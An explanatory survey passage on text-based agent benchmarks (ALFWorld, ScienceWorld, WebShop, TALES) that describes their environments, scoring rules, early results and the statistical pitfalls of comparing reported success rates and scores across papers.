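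Agents trained on a single task type did much better. On unseen games they completed 91% of the cool-and-place tasks, 83% of heat-and-place and 74% of clean-and-place, but only 39% of the tasks with a lamp. Three of the six single-task agents did better in unseen rooms than in seen ones, so new rooms were not reliably harder. But there were only 21 unseen cool-and-place games, so a single game changes that result by almost five points. The strongest current models complete all 12 of the ALFWorld games that Cui and colleagues use.

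### ScienceWorld's house and its physics

By 2022, the best AI systems could answer more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions on school science tests. Wang and colleagues built ScienceWorld to test whether such models could use this knowledge or were only retrieving answers. For example, a model that knows that ice melts on a stove should be able to find some ice and a stove, then melt the ice.

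They wrote a new simulator for this, because existing tools for text games were built around changes that the player causes. In ScienceWorld, a pot keeps heating and a plant keeps drying out while the agent is busy elsewhere. The simulator has several engines:

- **Heat.** Every object has a temperature and exchanges heat with whatever shares its container, at a rate that depends on its material. Stoves add heat and freezers remove it. An object that passes its melting, boiling or combustion point changes accordingly, and a hot object in a wooden cupboard can start a fire.
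- **Electricity.** The agent can wire batteries, solar panels, bulbs and motors into simple series circuits. Ordinary objects also have two terminals, so a metal fork can stand in for a wire.
- **Chemistry.** Certain mixtures produce a new substance. Salt and water make salt water, and two paints make a third colour.
- **Life.** Plants and animals pass through stages as long as they have what they need, and otherwise die. Bees carry pollen between flowers, and seeds inherit genes from both parents.
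- **Forces.** Blocks slide down inclined planes at a speed that depends on the angle and the surface.

The physics is deliberately simple. Circuits have no resistance, for instance, and the agent can't burn itself.

The experiments take place in ten locations in and around a single house: a kitchen, living room, bedroom, bathroom, hallway, workshop, art studio, greenhouse, foundry and outdoor area. These hold up to 200 types of object. The agent has 25 kinds of action, five of which take two objects, as in "pour water into cup". These five alone allow 5 × 200 × 200 = 200,000 combinations, most of them pointless. Like Jericho, ScienceWorld can supply a list of valid actions. It also has an easy mode, in which the agent can teleport between rooms, containers start open and flower pots are self-watering.

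### Thirty tasks and 7,207 variations

The 30 tasks cover ten topics, from changes of state to genetics. Each comes in many variations, which change the substance or organism involved, the starting room and the contents of the house. Some disable the stove, so the agent has to find another source of heat. The project's documentation, copied on Ecosyste.ms, lists 7,207 variations, but they are spread very unevenly across the tasks. One of the friction tasks has 1,386, the boiling task has 30 and the task on the life stages of animals has 10. Wang and colleagues average scores over tasks, so boiling counts as much as that friction task.

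Half of each task's variations are for training, a quarter for development (checking and adjusting an agent before the final test) and a quarter for testing. Wang and colleagues sorted them so that the development and test sets contain substances, animals and plants that never occur in training. In an example from *SwiftSage* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2023), an agent practises boiling water and then has to boil tin. ScienceWorld's rooms and the doors between them never change, whereas ALFWorld's unseen games set familiar chores in new rooms.

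The tasks also differ greatly in length. Lin and colleagues found that the average length of solutions from ScienceWorld's hand-written expert programs ranges from 7 actions, for picking out the longest-lived animal, to 132, for working out how an unknown plant inherits a trait. In four of the 30 tasks, the average exceeds the 100-step budget that Wang and colleagues set, so an agent that copied the expert exactly would often run out of steps. SwiftSage, the agent that Lin and colleagues built, often found shorter solutions.

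### How subgoals add up to a score

Each task has a few required goals, which are the same whatever method the agent uses. For melting, the agent must "focus on" the right substance and then turn it from solid to liquid. The "focus on" command has no physical effect. The agent uses it to indicate which object it means to work with, so that ice that happens to melt on a counter doesn't count as a successful experiment.

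The optional subgoals mark progress along a standard route, for example turning on the stove or warming the substance by 10°C. Meeting either kind of goal raises the score, which runs from 0 to 1.

The conductivity task shows how points accumulate. The agent has to find a metal fork in the kitchen, focus on it, and put it in a blue box if it conducts electricity or a green box if it doesn't. In Wang and colleagues' transcript, the agent picks up the fork and carries it to the workshop, which has a battery, wires and a red light bulb. It connects the fork into a circuit with the bulb, sees that the bulb is on, and moves the fork to the blue box. The marked milestones include reaching the room with the fork, reaching the room with the components and completing the circuit. The score passes through 0.5 and 0.7 and reaches 1.0 only when the fork is in the box.

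An agent can therefore earn 0.7 without answering the question. *ReflAct* (2025) counts a ScienceWorld score of 0.7 or higher as a success, which would include an agent that stopped before choosing a box. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) requires the full 1.0.

### Fatal mistakes

In ScienceWorld, unlike ALFWorld, an agent can make mistakes that it can't undo. The worst involve the "focus on" command. According to *One STEP at a time* (2024), focusing on the wrong object brings a penalty of −100, where a perfect score is 100, and resets the task. Lin and colleagues also found that one wrong use of the command can end a run with a negative score, and they designed SwiftSage to reduce this risk. It combines a small model that makes quick, routine choices with GPT-4, a much larger model, and the small model may not use "focus on" until the system has consulted GPT-4.

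Both studies leave the penalty out of their results. *One STEP at a time* records the highest positive score before the mistake, and Lin and colleagues use the last score that wasn't negative. Suppose an agent earns 70 points and then focuses on the wrong object. The simulator's final score is negative, but both studies would record 70, the same as for an agent that reached 70 and ran out of time without making a mistake. This is a reasonable way to measure progress, but it hides recklessness, and a researcher who kept the penalty would report lower averages for the same behaviour.

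Other mistakes are less abrupt. If a plant dies of thirst, for example, the agent can't grow it any further. Cui and colleagues note that the agent can reset the game by command if it realises that a task has become impossible.

### Known and unknown substances

A model can learn from text that metal forks conduct electricity without being able to test one. In the task above, it could skip the circuit and put the fork straight into the blue box. Wang and colleagues therefore paired the task with another in which the object is called something like "unknown substance B" and has randomly generated properties. The agent can't have learned from its training text whether substance B conducts, so it has to build the circuit or guess between two boxes. Similar pairs cover melting points, friction and genetics. The genetics pair uses the pea from Mendel's experiments as the known plant and an invented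 plant as the unknown one.

Agents that relied on memory should do better on the known version of each pair, but Wang and colleagues did not see this in 2022. Their best agent averaged 0.07 on known materials and 0.20 on unknown ones, and none of the agents moved around the house well enough for knowledge of materials to matter much.

In 2023, Lin and colleagues reported mixed results from two ways of prompting GPT-4 on the conductivity pair. With SayCan, in which the model proposes commands and a second program ranks the valid ones, GPT-4 scored 99.6 for named materials and 47.8 for unknown ones, as one would expect from an agent that looks up the answer. With ReAct, in which the model also writes down its intermediate thoughts, it scored 76.2 and 88.8 respectively. Each score comes from only ten variations, and the prompts included worked examples of the same task. The scores alone don't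 establish whether the agent tested the material, but its commands show whether it built a circuit before choosing a box.

### The first results and the problem of invalid actions

Wang and colleagues compared small agents that learned by reinforcement learning with much larger language models that learned by imitation. The strongest small agent was DRRN, which also led the first Jericho results. It trained on each task for 100,000 steps in each of eight parallel copies of the environment. The imitation models started from Macaw, a language model trained to answer science questions, then learned from more than 200,000 examples of expert actions. Some used behaviour cloning, which copies the expert directly, while the Text Decision Transformer also received the total reward still to come as input.

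| Agent | Parameters | How it chose commands | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRRN | 1.5 million | From the list of valid actions | 0.17 |
| KG-A2C (reinforcement learning with a map of known facts) | 5.5 million | By filling in templates | 0.11 |
| CALM (a language model proposes, reinforcement learning selects) | 131 million | From 30 commands proposed by the model | 0.05 |
| Behaviour cloning | 11 billion | Its own top suggestion that was valid | 0.08 |
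| Text Decision Transformer | 11 billion | Its own top suggestion that was valid | 0.08 |

An agent that picked valid actions at random averaged about 0.03. On one task, putting any non-living thing in a box, it scored 0.63 and beat all the trained agents.

DRRN did twice as well as models about 7,000 times its size. Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models are not necessarily better here, and that training in the environment uses data and parameters more efficiently than learning from fixed text. They suggested that how a model represents situations and sequences of actions may matter more than how much text it was trained on.

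Invalid actions explain part of the gap. The large models often wrote commands that sounded sensible but that ScienceWorld did not accept, and at first they scored zero. Wang and colleagues then had each model produce 16 candidates and ran the highest-ranked one that was on the list of valid actions, but few candidates were on it. DRRN chose from the whole list and never had to compose a command, so the comparison partly reflects this difference in how the agents produced actions.

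Another experiment in the same paper further weakens the conclusion. Imitation models with 770 million parameters, built from a smaller version of Macaw, averaged 0.17 with behaviour cloning and 0.15 with the Text Decision Transformer. The behaviour cloning model therefore matched DRRN without any reinforcement learning. Something evidently went wrong specifically with the 11-billion-parameter models, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that poorly chosen training settings could be the cause.

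Lin and colleagues later got much better results from imitation learning. They trained a 770-million-parameter model on the same kind of expert demonstrations, but its input included its last ten actions and their results, while the earlier models had received only the previous step. They also reduced the number of overrepresented tasks and uninformative actions in the training data. On its own, this model scored 49.2 out of 100, against 14.7 for the 11-billion-parameter Text Decision Transformer on the same test. Much of the early failure therefore came from the models' input and training rather than from any general limit on learning from demonstrations.

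Ai2, the research institute that helped develop ScienceWorld, says in its retrospective *evaluating scientific discovery agents* that models with high exam scores got less than 10% on the experiments in 2022. It calls this the difference between "book smarts" and "street smarts". The claim about scores is accurate for the 11-billion-parameter models but not for the smaller ones. Ai2 puts the best models of early 2025 in the low 80s, and the best scores in Cui and colleagues' more recent tests are above 90.

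## Simulated shopping: WebShop

In WebShop, the agent shops on a simulated website. It reads a request, looks for a product that fits, selects options such as size and colour, and clicks "Buy Now". Yao and colleagues at Princeton University built WebShop to expose agents to the language of real web pages. Sellers wrote the product texts and crowdworkers wrote the requests, so the wording is far less regular than ALFWorld's templates.

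### The shop and its pages

The catalogue holds 1,181,436 products copied from amazon.com in five categories: fashion, makeup, electronics, furniture and food. A product's title and details run to 263 words on average. Many products come in several versions, and the catalogue as a whole has 842,849 different options. The shop has four types of page:

| Page | What it shows | What the agent can do there |
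|---|---|---|
| Search | A search bar | Enter a query, such as "red shoes" |
| Results | Ten products with their prices | Open a product, turn the page, search again |
| Item | One product with its price and options | Select options, open the details, buy, search again |
| Item detail | The product's description or overview | Return to the item page, search again |

The agent types text only in the search bar and otherwise picks one of the buttons on the page. A human shopper sees the same buttons, so, unlike a list of admissible actions, they give the agent no privileged information. Buying ends the episode, and no earlier action earns a reward.

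The search engine uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It returns 50 products, always the same ones for a given query. Because it matches words and not meanings, the wording of a query affects the results. One request was for white blackout shades, 66 inches wide and 66 inches high. The person doing this task first searched in nearly those words, opened a product and went back. Sellers often abbreviate measurements, and a search for "66 x 66 blackout shades" found a product available in exactly that size. The person selected the size and a white version, bought the shades and earned the full reward after eight actions.

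### How workers wrote the requests

To score a purchase, a program needs a list of facts about each product. The listings already included prices and options. For other qualities, Yao and colleagues compiled attributes, short phrases such as "waterproof" that the environment stores for each product but never shows to the agent as a list. They scored pairs of adjacent words from the titles and descriptions by TF-IDF, a measure that favours phrases common in one text but rare in the others. Then they read the 200 highest-scoring pairs in each category and kept those that described a specific property. For example, they kept "dry skin" because a cream can be good for dry skin, but removed "oz ml" because it means nothing and "hair color" because it is too vague. This left 670 attributes, with an average of 3.1 per product.

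A crowdworker then saw one target product, with its title, category, attributes and options. The worker selected at least one attribute, and at least one option if the product had any, and wrote a request that included them. The sample given to workers pairs a pack of eye masks with a request for a large, blue hyaluronic acid eye patch that works on dark circles. Workers had to sound natural and avoid copying the title. They earned 15 cents per request and wrote 12,087 requests, which averaged about 16 words.

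The environment adds a price limit somewhat above the target's price. The original code draws some prices and all the limits at random, so the same task can differ slightly between runs. *ExpeL* (2023) replaced the random draws with averages to make its experiments repeatable, and *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) fixed the random seed.

Yao and colleagues divided the requests at random into 10,587 for training, 1,000 for development and 500 for testing, so the test requests involve the same kinds of product as the training requests. WebShop has no counterpart to ALFWorld's unseen rooms, although they suggest that splitting the requests by product category could provide one.

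### How the reward works

The reward for a purchase is

*r* = *k* × (*i* + *j* + *p*) / (*m* + *n* + 1),

where the request asks for *m* attributes and *n* options, and the purchase has *i* of those attributes and *j* of those options. The value of *p* is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise. The multiplier *k*, between 0 and 1, reflects whether the agent bought the right type of product.

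Yao and colleagues give the example of a request for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. Behind this request are two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole") and one option (the colour), so the denominator is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. With *k* at 1 for the shoes, some possible purchases would earn the following:

| Purchase | Calculation | Reward |
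|---|---|---|
| The right shoe, with the colour selected | (2 + 1 + 1) / 4 | 1 |
| The right shoe, with no colour selected | (2 + 0 + 1) / 4 | 0.75 |
| A shoe in the right colour and price range, with neither attribute | (0 + 1 + 1) / 4 | 0.5 |
| A product of an entirely different type | 0 × any fraction | 0 |

A purchase counts as a success only if it earns the full reward of 1. An agent that buys the right shoe but forgets to select the colour fails the task, though its reward of 0.75 still counts toward the average. All requirements have equal weight, so forgetting the colour lowers the reward as much as buying a shoe that isn't waterproof. The agent doesn't have to find the target product. If someone asks for a red shirt, any shirt that meets the listed requirements can earn 1.

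The multiplier, *k*, lowers the reward for products that share features with the target but serve a different purpose. Butter and plant-based meat, for instance, may both be cruelty-free, free of genetically modified ingredients and sold in packs of two. To tell them apart, the program compares the nouns in the two products' titles. According to *AgentBench* (2023), *k* is 0 if the titles have no nouns in common, 0.1 if the overlap is below 0.1, 0.5 if the overlap is at most 0.2 and the products' categories don't match, and 1 in all other cases. (The WebShop paper gives a different condition for 0.5, presumably a misprint, since it would halve the reward for buying the target itself.) One human shopper, asked for a lead-free birthday cake candle in a jar, bought a birthday candle in a tin and earned 0.03, a reward so small that it is possible only when *k* is 0.1.

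### The first agents and the human experts

The 2022 agents combined two small language models, BART to write search queries and BERT to choose among the buttons. Both first learned from recorded human sessions. Reinforcement learning then adjusted BERT, which also learned to pick from ten queries that BART suggested. The baseline was the fixed rule mentioned earlier, which buys the first result and selects no options.

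*Learning Language through Interactions with the Digital World* (Yang, 2023), a thesis by one of WebShop's creators, breaks the scores down by type of requirement. All figures except those in the last column are out of 100.

| Shopper | Task score | Success rate | Attributes | Options | Type | Price | Pages visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 45.6 | 9.6 | 66.6 | 0.0 | 80.5 | 86.0 | 3.0 |
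| Imitation | 59.9 | 29.1 | 69.3 | 45.2 | 86.4 | 84.0 | 9.4 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7 | 74.0 | 38.9 | 89.7 | 88.7 | 4.5 |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 | 94.4 | 97.7 | 11.3 |

The fixed rule earned almost half of the available reward without making any decisions. It never matched an option, so its few successes must have come from requests that didn't require one. A task score in the forties is therefore close to what the search engine achieves on its own.

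The breakdown helps to explain why reinforcement learning raised the score but not the success rate. The agent that had only imitated people sometimes visited as many as 90 pages in an episode. After reinforcement learning, no episode exceeded five pages, and the agent always made one search and opened one product. With the blackout shades, it searched for a width of 65 inches instead of 66, then bought a product without choosing a size, earning 0.2. Over the whole test set, its purchases matched the requested attributes, type and price better than before, so the score rose even though it chose options less well.

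Yao and colleagues describe the trained agent as greedier and less inclined to explore, and suggest rewarding exploration during training. The reward formula helps to explain why training favoured greedier behaviour. Suppose one agent buys the perfect sneaker half the time and otherwise buys a shoe worth 0.25. Its average reward is 0.625 and its success rate is 50%. If another agent always buys the right shoe but never selects the colour, it averages 0.75 and never succeeds. Training that maximises average reward would favour the second agent. The actual changes were much smaller. Average reward rose by 2.5 points and the success rate fell by 0.4, which is too small a drop on 500 tasks to mean much by itself. The fall in the option score, from 45.2 to 38.9, is better evidence that the agent's behaviour changed.

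The experts in the table were crowdworkers. Yao and colleagues trained 13 of them, paid them 70 cents per episode and counted the best seven as experts. The best worker succeeded on 69.5% of tasks and the worst on 10%, about as often as the fixed rule. Workers often failed through impatience, and some searched once and bought the first plausible item. Yao and colleagues also told workers to disregard product photos and look for options worded almost exactly as in the request, explaining that "you need to hack the search engine a little bit." The human figures therefore measure how well people follow WebShop's matching rules, which is not quite the same as how well they shop. Language models trained on WebShop have since passed both human figures.

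The photos made little difference to the agents either. Removing them lowered the imitation agent's score from 60.6 to 60.3, which is unsurprising because neither the requests nor the reward depends on images. Removing BERT's pretraining on ordinary text cut the success rate by nearly two-thirds.

### The choice oracle and the limits of search

A purchase can fail because the search found nothing suitable or because the agent chose badly from the results. To separate these causes, Yao and colleagues built a choice oracle, a program that can read the hidden attributes and the reward function. Given a search query, it tries every combination of options for all 50 results and buys the one with the highest reward. This can take thousands of steps per task, so the oracle is useful for measurement but impractical as an agent.

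| Query given to the oracle | Task score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The full text of the request | 94.9 | 85.4% |
| BART's best query | 94.5 | 84.2% |
| A human expert's first query | 94.5 | 85.6% |
| A human expert's last query | 95.5 | 87.8% |

When the oracle used the same query as the fixed rule, the full text of the request, it raised the success rate from 9.6% to 85.4%. Most of the early agents' failures therefore came from poor choices. The oracle always makes the best choice, so it fails only when none of the 50 products meets every requirement, which happened in 12 to 16% of tasks, depending on the query. An agent that relies on one such query cannot do better than the oracle, whatever model it runs on. It can exceed this limit only by searching again with different words, and the experts gained only about two percentage points by rewording their searches.

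An agent without access to the hidden data may well have a lower maximum score than the oracle. The oracle can read the attributes recorded for each product, but a shopper has to infer them from the page, so two products that look equally suitable can earn different rewards.

When the query is the text of the request, the target is missing from the 50 results more than half the time, yet the oracle still succeeds in 85.4% of tasks. It must therefore earn the full reward with a different product in at least a third of tasks.

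In *ChatShop*, Chen, Wiseman and Dhingra (2024) questioned whether WebShop needs an interactive agent. They searched once with the text of the request, collected the details of all 50 results automatically and trained a small BERT model to rank them. The top-ranked product was a correct choice for 78.3% of the development tasks, compared with the experts' 59.6%. They concluded that WebShop mainly tests whether a model can match a request to a product description, and that navigating the site takes little planning. The comparison unfairly favours their method because they left out the selection of options, the part of the task on which both people and agents did worst. Their main point doesn't depend on this comparison, because a request that states every requirement at the start gives the agent no reason to ask questions or change its mind, as real shoppers do.

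Recent failure analyses support the same conclusion. *HarnessX* (2026), which presents a method for automatically revising an agent's harness, found that early failures were mostly loops, in which the agent kept rewording its query or paging through results. After the revisions reduced these loops, buying the wrong product was the most common failure, at 46% of the total. In *SkillPyramid* (2026), agents that searched and browsed correctly still picked the wrong size, colour or variant.

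The limit set by search also depends on the size of the shop, and many studies use a smaller one. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) uses 1,000 products, while *Repairs for Whom?* uses 100,000 and the 1,021 requests that concern them. A search returns one in 20 products from a 1,000-product shop, but only about one in 24,000 from the full catalogue. The right product is probably much easier to find in the small shop, although there are fewer substitutes for it. WebShop scores are comparable only if the catalogues are the same, and the oracle's results apply only to the full catalogue.

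### Errors in the reward

Yao and colleagues checked the reward by rescoring purchases by hand. For 100 purchases by expert workers, the average score was 81.5 from the program and 89.9 by hand. Most of the difference came from exact matching. If a request asked for a lightweight product, the program gave no credit for one described as "easy to carry", or even as "light weight". When scored by hand, the attribute score rose from 78.1 to 88.2 and the option score from 56.1 to 66.8.

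WebShop concludes that the automatic reward is a reasonably close lower bound on real performance. However, the manual check used the same formula and differed mainly by giving credit for near-matches, so it was much better suited to finding purchases the program had undervalued than bad purchases it had overvalued.

Yang, Chen and Narasimhan, in *Towards an Enhanced, Faithful, and Adaptable Web Interaction Environment*, rewrote the scoring function to accept synonyms and similar wording, which brought the experts' average to 87.7. Yang reports that the new version never exceeded the manual score in 200 episodes. It still missed some matches, such as "three" and "3", and could wrongly match "blue" the colour with "blue" the mood.

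Outside researchers found similar errors. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *LASER*, built a GPT-4 agent that succeeded on half of the test tasks, then examined 30 of its failures on the development set. They judged that the product met the request in nine cases, including a green table lamp for a living room, within the budget, that scored 0.666. In 12 others, a sensible query had returned nothing suitable. Only the remaining nine were the agent's mistakes, such as buying women's shoes in the right colour and size but without the requested high heels. The sample is small, and the researchers were judging their own agent. If the proportions held for all its failures, though, about 15% of all tasks would be acceptable purchases marked as failures.

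Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the manual labelling of attributes may reflect how much the labeller knew about each kind of product. Some attributes, such as "easy to use", are so general that they hardly narrow the choice. A request can also include an option so specific that it identifies the product. For example, an agent could search for "d17(dedicated right, back)" and ignore the rest of the request.

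Requests also exist for only about 1% of the products, because people had to write each one. Yang tested whether a language model could do part of this work by predicting a product's attributes from its description, and the model reached 72% accuracy. He also asked 75 people to complete a WebShop task and say what information was missing. Customer ratings and reviews came up most often, with 53 mentions, followed by similar products and frequently asked questions. He then added a reviews tab to the item page.

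## What success rates and scores measure

Reinforcement learning raised the average reward of WebShop's first agents but slightly reduced the number of tasks they completed. This can happen in any environment that gives partial credit, so a reader comparing two agents needs to know which measure each paper reports. The number of tasks and the test conditions also affect results, often by more than the reported differences between methods.

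### Four measures of the same behaviour

Two other measures are related to the success rate and the task score. ALFRED's goal-condition rate is the share of a task's conditions that hold when the episode ends. Jericho's normalised score is the share of a game's maximum points that the agent earns, averaged over games.

In the invented example below, two agents play four games. The points could be treasures in an adventure game, subgoals in ScienceWorld or conditions in ALFRED.

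| | Points available | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Game 2 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Game 3 | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Game 4 | 350 | 70 | 35 |
| **Success rate** | | 50% | 0% |
| **Average normalised score** | | 55 | 60 |
| **Share of all points** | | 23% | 17% |

Agent A finishes two games and agent B finishes none, but B has the higher normalised score because it comes close to finishing three. A has the higher raw total because game 4 has 90% of the points. Normalising keeps one long game from dominating the result, but it also makes a point in game 1 count 35 times as much as a point in game 4.

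The best measure depends on the purpose. Success rate works well when a partly completed task has little use, such as when an agent puts a potato in the right place but doesn't heat it as asked. In games that no agent can finish, the success rate is always zero, so researchers can measure progress only with a score that gives partial credit.

*Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compares its training method, EFCA, with the earlier GraphGPO, and task score and success rate rank the two methods differently. On WebShop, with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, EFCA has the higher task score (89.8 against 89.3) and GraphGPO the higher success rate (78.7% against 75.9%). The same reversal occurs with a model of 7 billion parameters. WebShop counts a purchase as a success only if it meets every requirement, so GraphGPO bought fully matching products more often.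 Huo and colleagues, however, take the task score as evidence that EFCA finds better-matched products and that GraphGPO is better at simply completing a purchase.

The two figures together also give the average score of failed episodes. With both on a scale from 0 to 1, a task score *S* and a success rate *p* imply an average of (*S* − *p*) / (1 − *p*). With the smaller model, EFCA failed more often than GraphGPO, but its failed episodes scored higher on average, at about 0.58 compared with 0.50.

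### When partial credit flatters an agent

In Wang and colleagues' ScienceWorld results, a random agent scored 0.63 on putting a non-living thing in a box and between 0.00 and 0.07 on each of the other 29 tasks. It scored only 0.03 on finding a living thing, which requires the same kinds of action as the non-living task. This is probably because almost everything in a house is non-living, so an agent that focuses on an object at random will usually pick a suitable one and earn most of the credit.

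This task accounts for about two-thirds of the random agent's total. Without it, the agent's average would fall from 0.03 to 0.01. The task also made the trained agents look more capable than they were. Most of the reinforcement-learning agents quickly earned the larger part of the score but had trouble carrying the object to the box.

A simple correction is to measure how much of the distance between the random agent and a perfect score an agent covers:

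(score − random score) / (1 − random score).

DRRN, the best of the early agents, had its highest raw score, 0.56, on the non-living task. Correcting for random play lowers that score to −0.19, because a random agent did better. DRRN's score for identifying the longest-lived animal only falls from 0.48 to 0.47. A benchmark average can hide this difference, so a paper that reports partial credit should also report a random agent's score on each task. WebShop has a similar baseline, since an agent can score in the forties by buying the first search result.

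### Sampling error

A test uses a limited number of tasks, and another set of similar tasks would give a somewhat different result. The standard error estimates the typical size of this difference. For a success rate *p* measured on *n* tasks, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

At 90% success on ALFWorld's 134 unseen games, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 134), or 2.6 percentage points. An approximate 95% range is the measured rate plus or minus two standard errors, or about 85% to 95%. If two agents are tested on separate sets of tasks and each has this standard error, the standard error of the gap between their success rates is √2 times as large. The last column below shows the smallest gap that chance in the selection of tasks is unlikely to explain, by the usual 5% criterion.

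| Test set | Success rate | Standard error (points) | Gap needed between two agents (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 unseen games | 90% | 2.6 | 7.2 |
| ALFWorld, all 274 test games | 90% | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| WebShop, 500 test tasks | 75% | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| WebShop, 64 tasks | 75% | 5.4 | 15.0 |

Many published gains are much smaller. On ALFWorld, Huo and colleagues report an advantage of 0.72 points over GraphGPO with the larger model, or one game in 140. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* introduces MCGPO, an extension of GraphGPO, and reports average gains over GraphGPO with Qwen2.5 models of 1.0 and 1.5 points on ALFWorld and 1.1 and 0.5 points on WebShop. At 90% success, each agent would have to play about 6,900 separate games for a one-point gap to meet the 5% criterion.

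The formula also gives an upper limit on the standard error when tasks are scored between 0 and 1, because scores with partial credit vary less than zeros and ones with the same average. A WebShop score of 89 on 500 tasks therefore has a standard error of at most 1.4 points.

These calculations assume that the benchmark's tasks are a random sample of the tasks that matter. They give no information about kinds of task that the benchmark leaves out.

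### Paired comparisons and repeated training

Researchers can reduce the standard error of the gap between two agents by giving both the same tasks, because a hard task is then hard for both. Only the tasks on which the agents differ contribute to the gap. Suppose that agent A completes 380 of 500 shopping tasks and agent B completes 375, with 25 tasks that only A completes and 20 that only B completes. The gap is 1 percentage point, which is still smaller than its standard error of about √45 / 500, or 1.3 points. If the agents had been given separate sets of 500 tasks, the standard error would be about 2.7 points.

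Pairing the tasks does not deal with luck in training. Reinforcement learning involves many random choices, such as which tasks come first and which actions the agent tries. A number called the seed determines these choices, and the same method can produce noticeably different agents with different seeds. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* gives the results of each training run. These are its WebShop success rates for the 7-billion-parameter model:

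| Seed | GraphGPO | MCGPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.06% | 84.84% | +5.78 |
| 1 | 81.09% | 83.28% | +2.19 |
| 2 | 82.03% | 75.47% | −6.56 |
| Average | 80.73% | 81.20% | +0.47 |

MCGPO's runs differ from one another by more than nine points, about twenty times the average gain. The paper's 95% interval for that gain runs from −15.3 to +16.2. The intervals for the other three Qwen2.5 comparisons also include zero, so these runs don't establish that MCGPO is better in any of the four.

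The results also depend on when the researchers test the agents. Each figure in the table averages the last five evaluations of a run, which is sensible because a single evaluation is noisy. The paper also reports the final evaluation alone. Averaged over the three seeds, the final scores are exactly tied in two of the four comparisons, with a gain of 1.0 point in one and a loss of 0.8 points in the other.

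The evidence is better for two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, where MCGPO gained 4.0 and 5.2 points on WebShop. The same formula gives intervals of about −0.1 to 8.0 and −3.7 to 14.0. Both include zero, so neither gain is conclusive by itself. However, MCGPO scored higher with all three seeds for both models, which would happen about once in 64 times if the methods were equally good.

All these runs are tested on the same 128 tasks, so training with more seeds would compare the methods more precisely on those tasks but would not show whether the advantage carries over to others. More seeds also cannot correct for one method having had better-chosen settings.

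Papers also use "seeds" to mean repeated tests of the same trained agent. *G-Skill* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains each agent once and tests it five times with different random choices of words. The reported spread comes from those five tests, so it leaves out luck in training and in the selection of tasks. The paper names the lack of independent training runs as a limitation. Its method raised WebShop success from 62.8% to 89.4% in one comparison, far more than the selection of 64 tasks could explain. But a smaller difference, 84.1% against 85.3%, amounts to less than one task in 64.

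### Different tests under the same name

Two papers can both report "ALFWorld" and "WebShop" results and still have used different tests. The variation is considerable even among papers from 2026.

| Study | ALFWorld games | WebShop tasks | WebShop step budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* | 128 | 128 | 15 |
| Hou and colleagues | 140, all seen | 64 | 15 |
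| Wang, Li and colleagues | 274, seen and unseen | 500 | 15 |

The last row refers to *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its agent completed 94.1% of the seen ALFWorld games and 89.6% of the unseen ones, so the choice of test set alone can change the success rate by 4.5 percentage points.

Huo and colleagues allow 30 steps on WebShop, twice as many as the others. This probably makes little difference to trained agents, which tend to finish early. In one GraphGPO run for the MCGPO comparison, episodes averaged about five steps over all of training. The extra steps would be more useful to an untrained model that keeps rewording its search.

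The remaining details can greatly affect a method's score. GiGPO, a training method that Feng and colleagues introduced in 2025, appears in several of these papers with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. Wang, Li and colleagues measured a WebShop success rate of 57.0% in their own experiments, where they trained only a small set of added parameters and didn't let the model write out its reasoning before acting. The MCGPO paper lists 65.0% and 67.4% for two versions of the method, and Huo and colleagues list 73.8%, all taken from earlier papers. Since results for this one method differ by almost 17 points, a one-point difference between papers is meaningless unless they share the same setup.

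Copying results also carries over mistakes. In Huo and colleagues' main table, another earlier method, HGPO, has the same results, including standard deviations, for the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models. The larger model's row is probably wrong, because the smaller model also scores 91.99 on ALFWorld in a separate test without EFCA's changes. Their reported 4.0-point gain over HGPO for the larger model is therefore unreliable.

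Studies may also differ in the size of the WebShop catalogue they use, since at least two of the 2026 papers discussed earlier use a reduced one. Wang, Li and colleagues draw on all 12,087 requests, which suggests they use the full catalogue, because a smaller one would lack most of the requested products. It is unclear whether the training code that many researchers share loads the full catalogue.

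In the full shop, even the choice oracle succeeded on at most 87.8% of tasks with a single search. Hou and colleagues report 92.8% for their best agent, whose episodes usually lasted only three or four steps, leaving little time for a second search. The higher score could be due to an easy selection of 64 tasks or to a smaller catalogue.

### The TALES suite

One way to avoid these differences is to test many models with the same code. Cui and colleagues do this in TALES, which combines 122 tasks from five collections: 10 TextWorld cooking games, 16 games from TextWorldExpress, 12 from ALFWorld, 30 from ScienceWorld and 54 from Jericho. As of late 2026, they have tested 76 model configurations, counting one model with two reasoning settings as two. Every model gets the same short prompt and normally plays each game five times, for up to 100 steps each time.

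The suite also includes a simple preliminary test, Simon Says, in which the model only has to repeat commands, either one at a time or from a list given at the start. Scores on this test correlate at 0.79 with scores on the whole suite. Cui and colleagues recommend that researchers whose model fails it stop there to save the resources needed to run the rest.

The table shows selected results on a scale of 0 to 100. The walkthrough row gives the score a prepared solution reaches in 100 steps.

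| Model | TextWorld | TextWorldExpress | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Jericho | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (one run) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93.3 | 22.8 | 64.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | 95.0 | 22.2 | 63.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | 96.3 | 19.0 | 62.8 |
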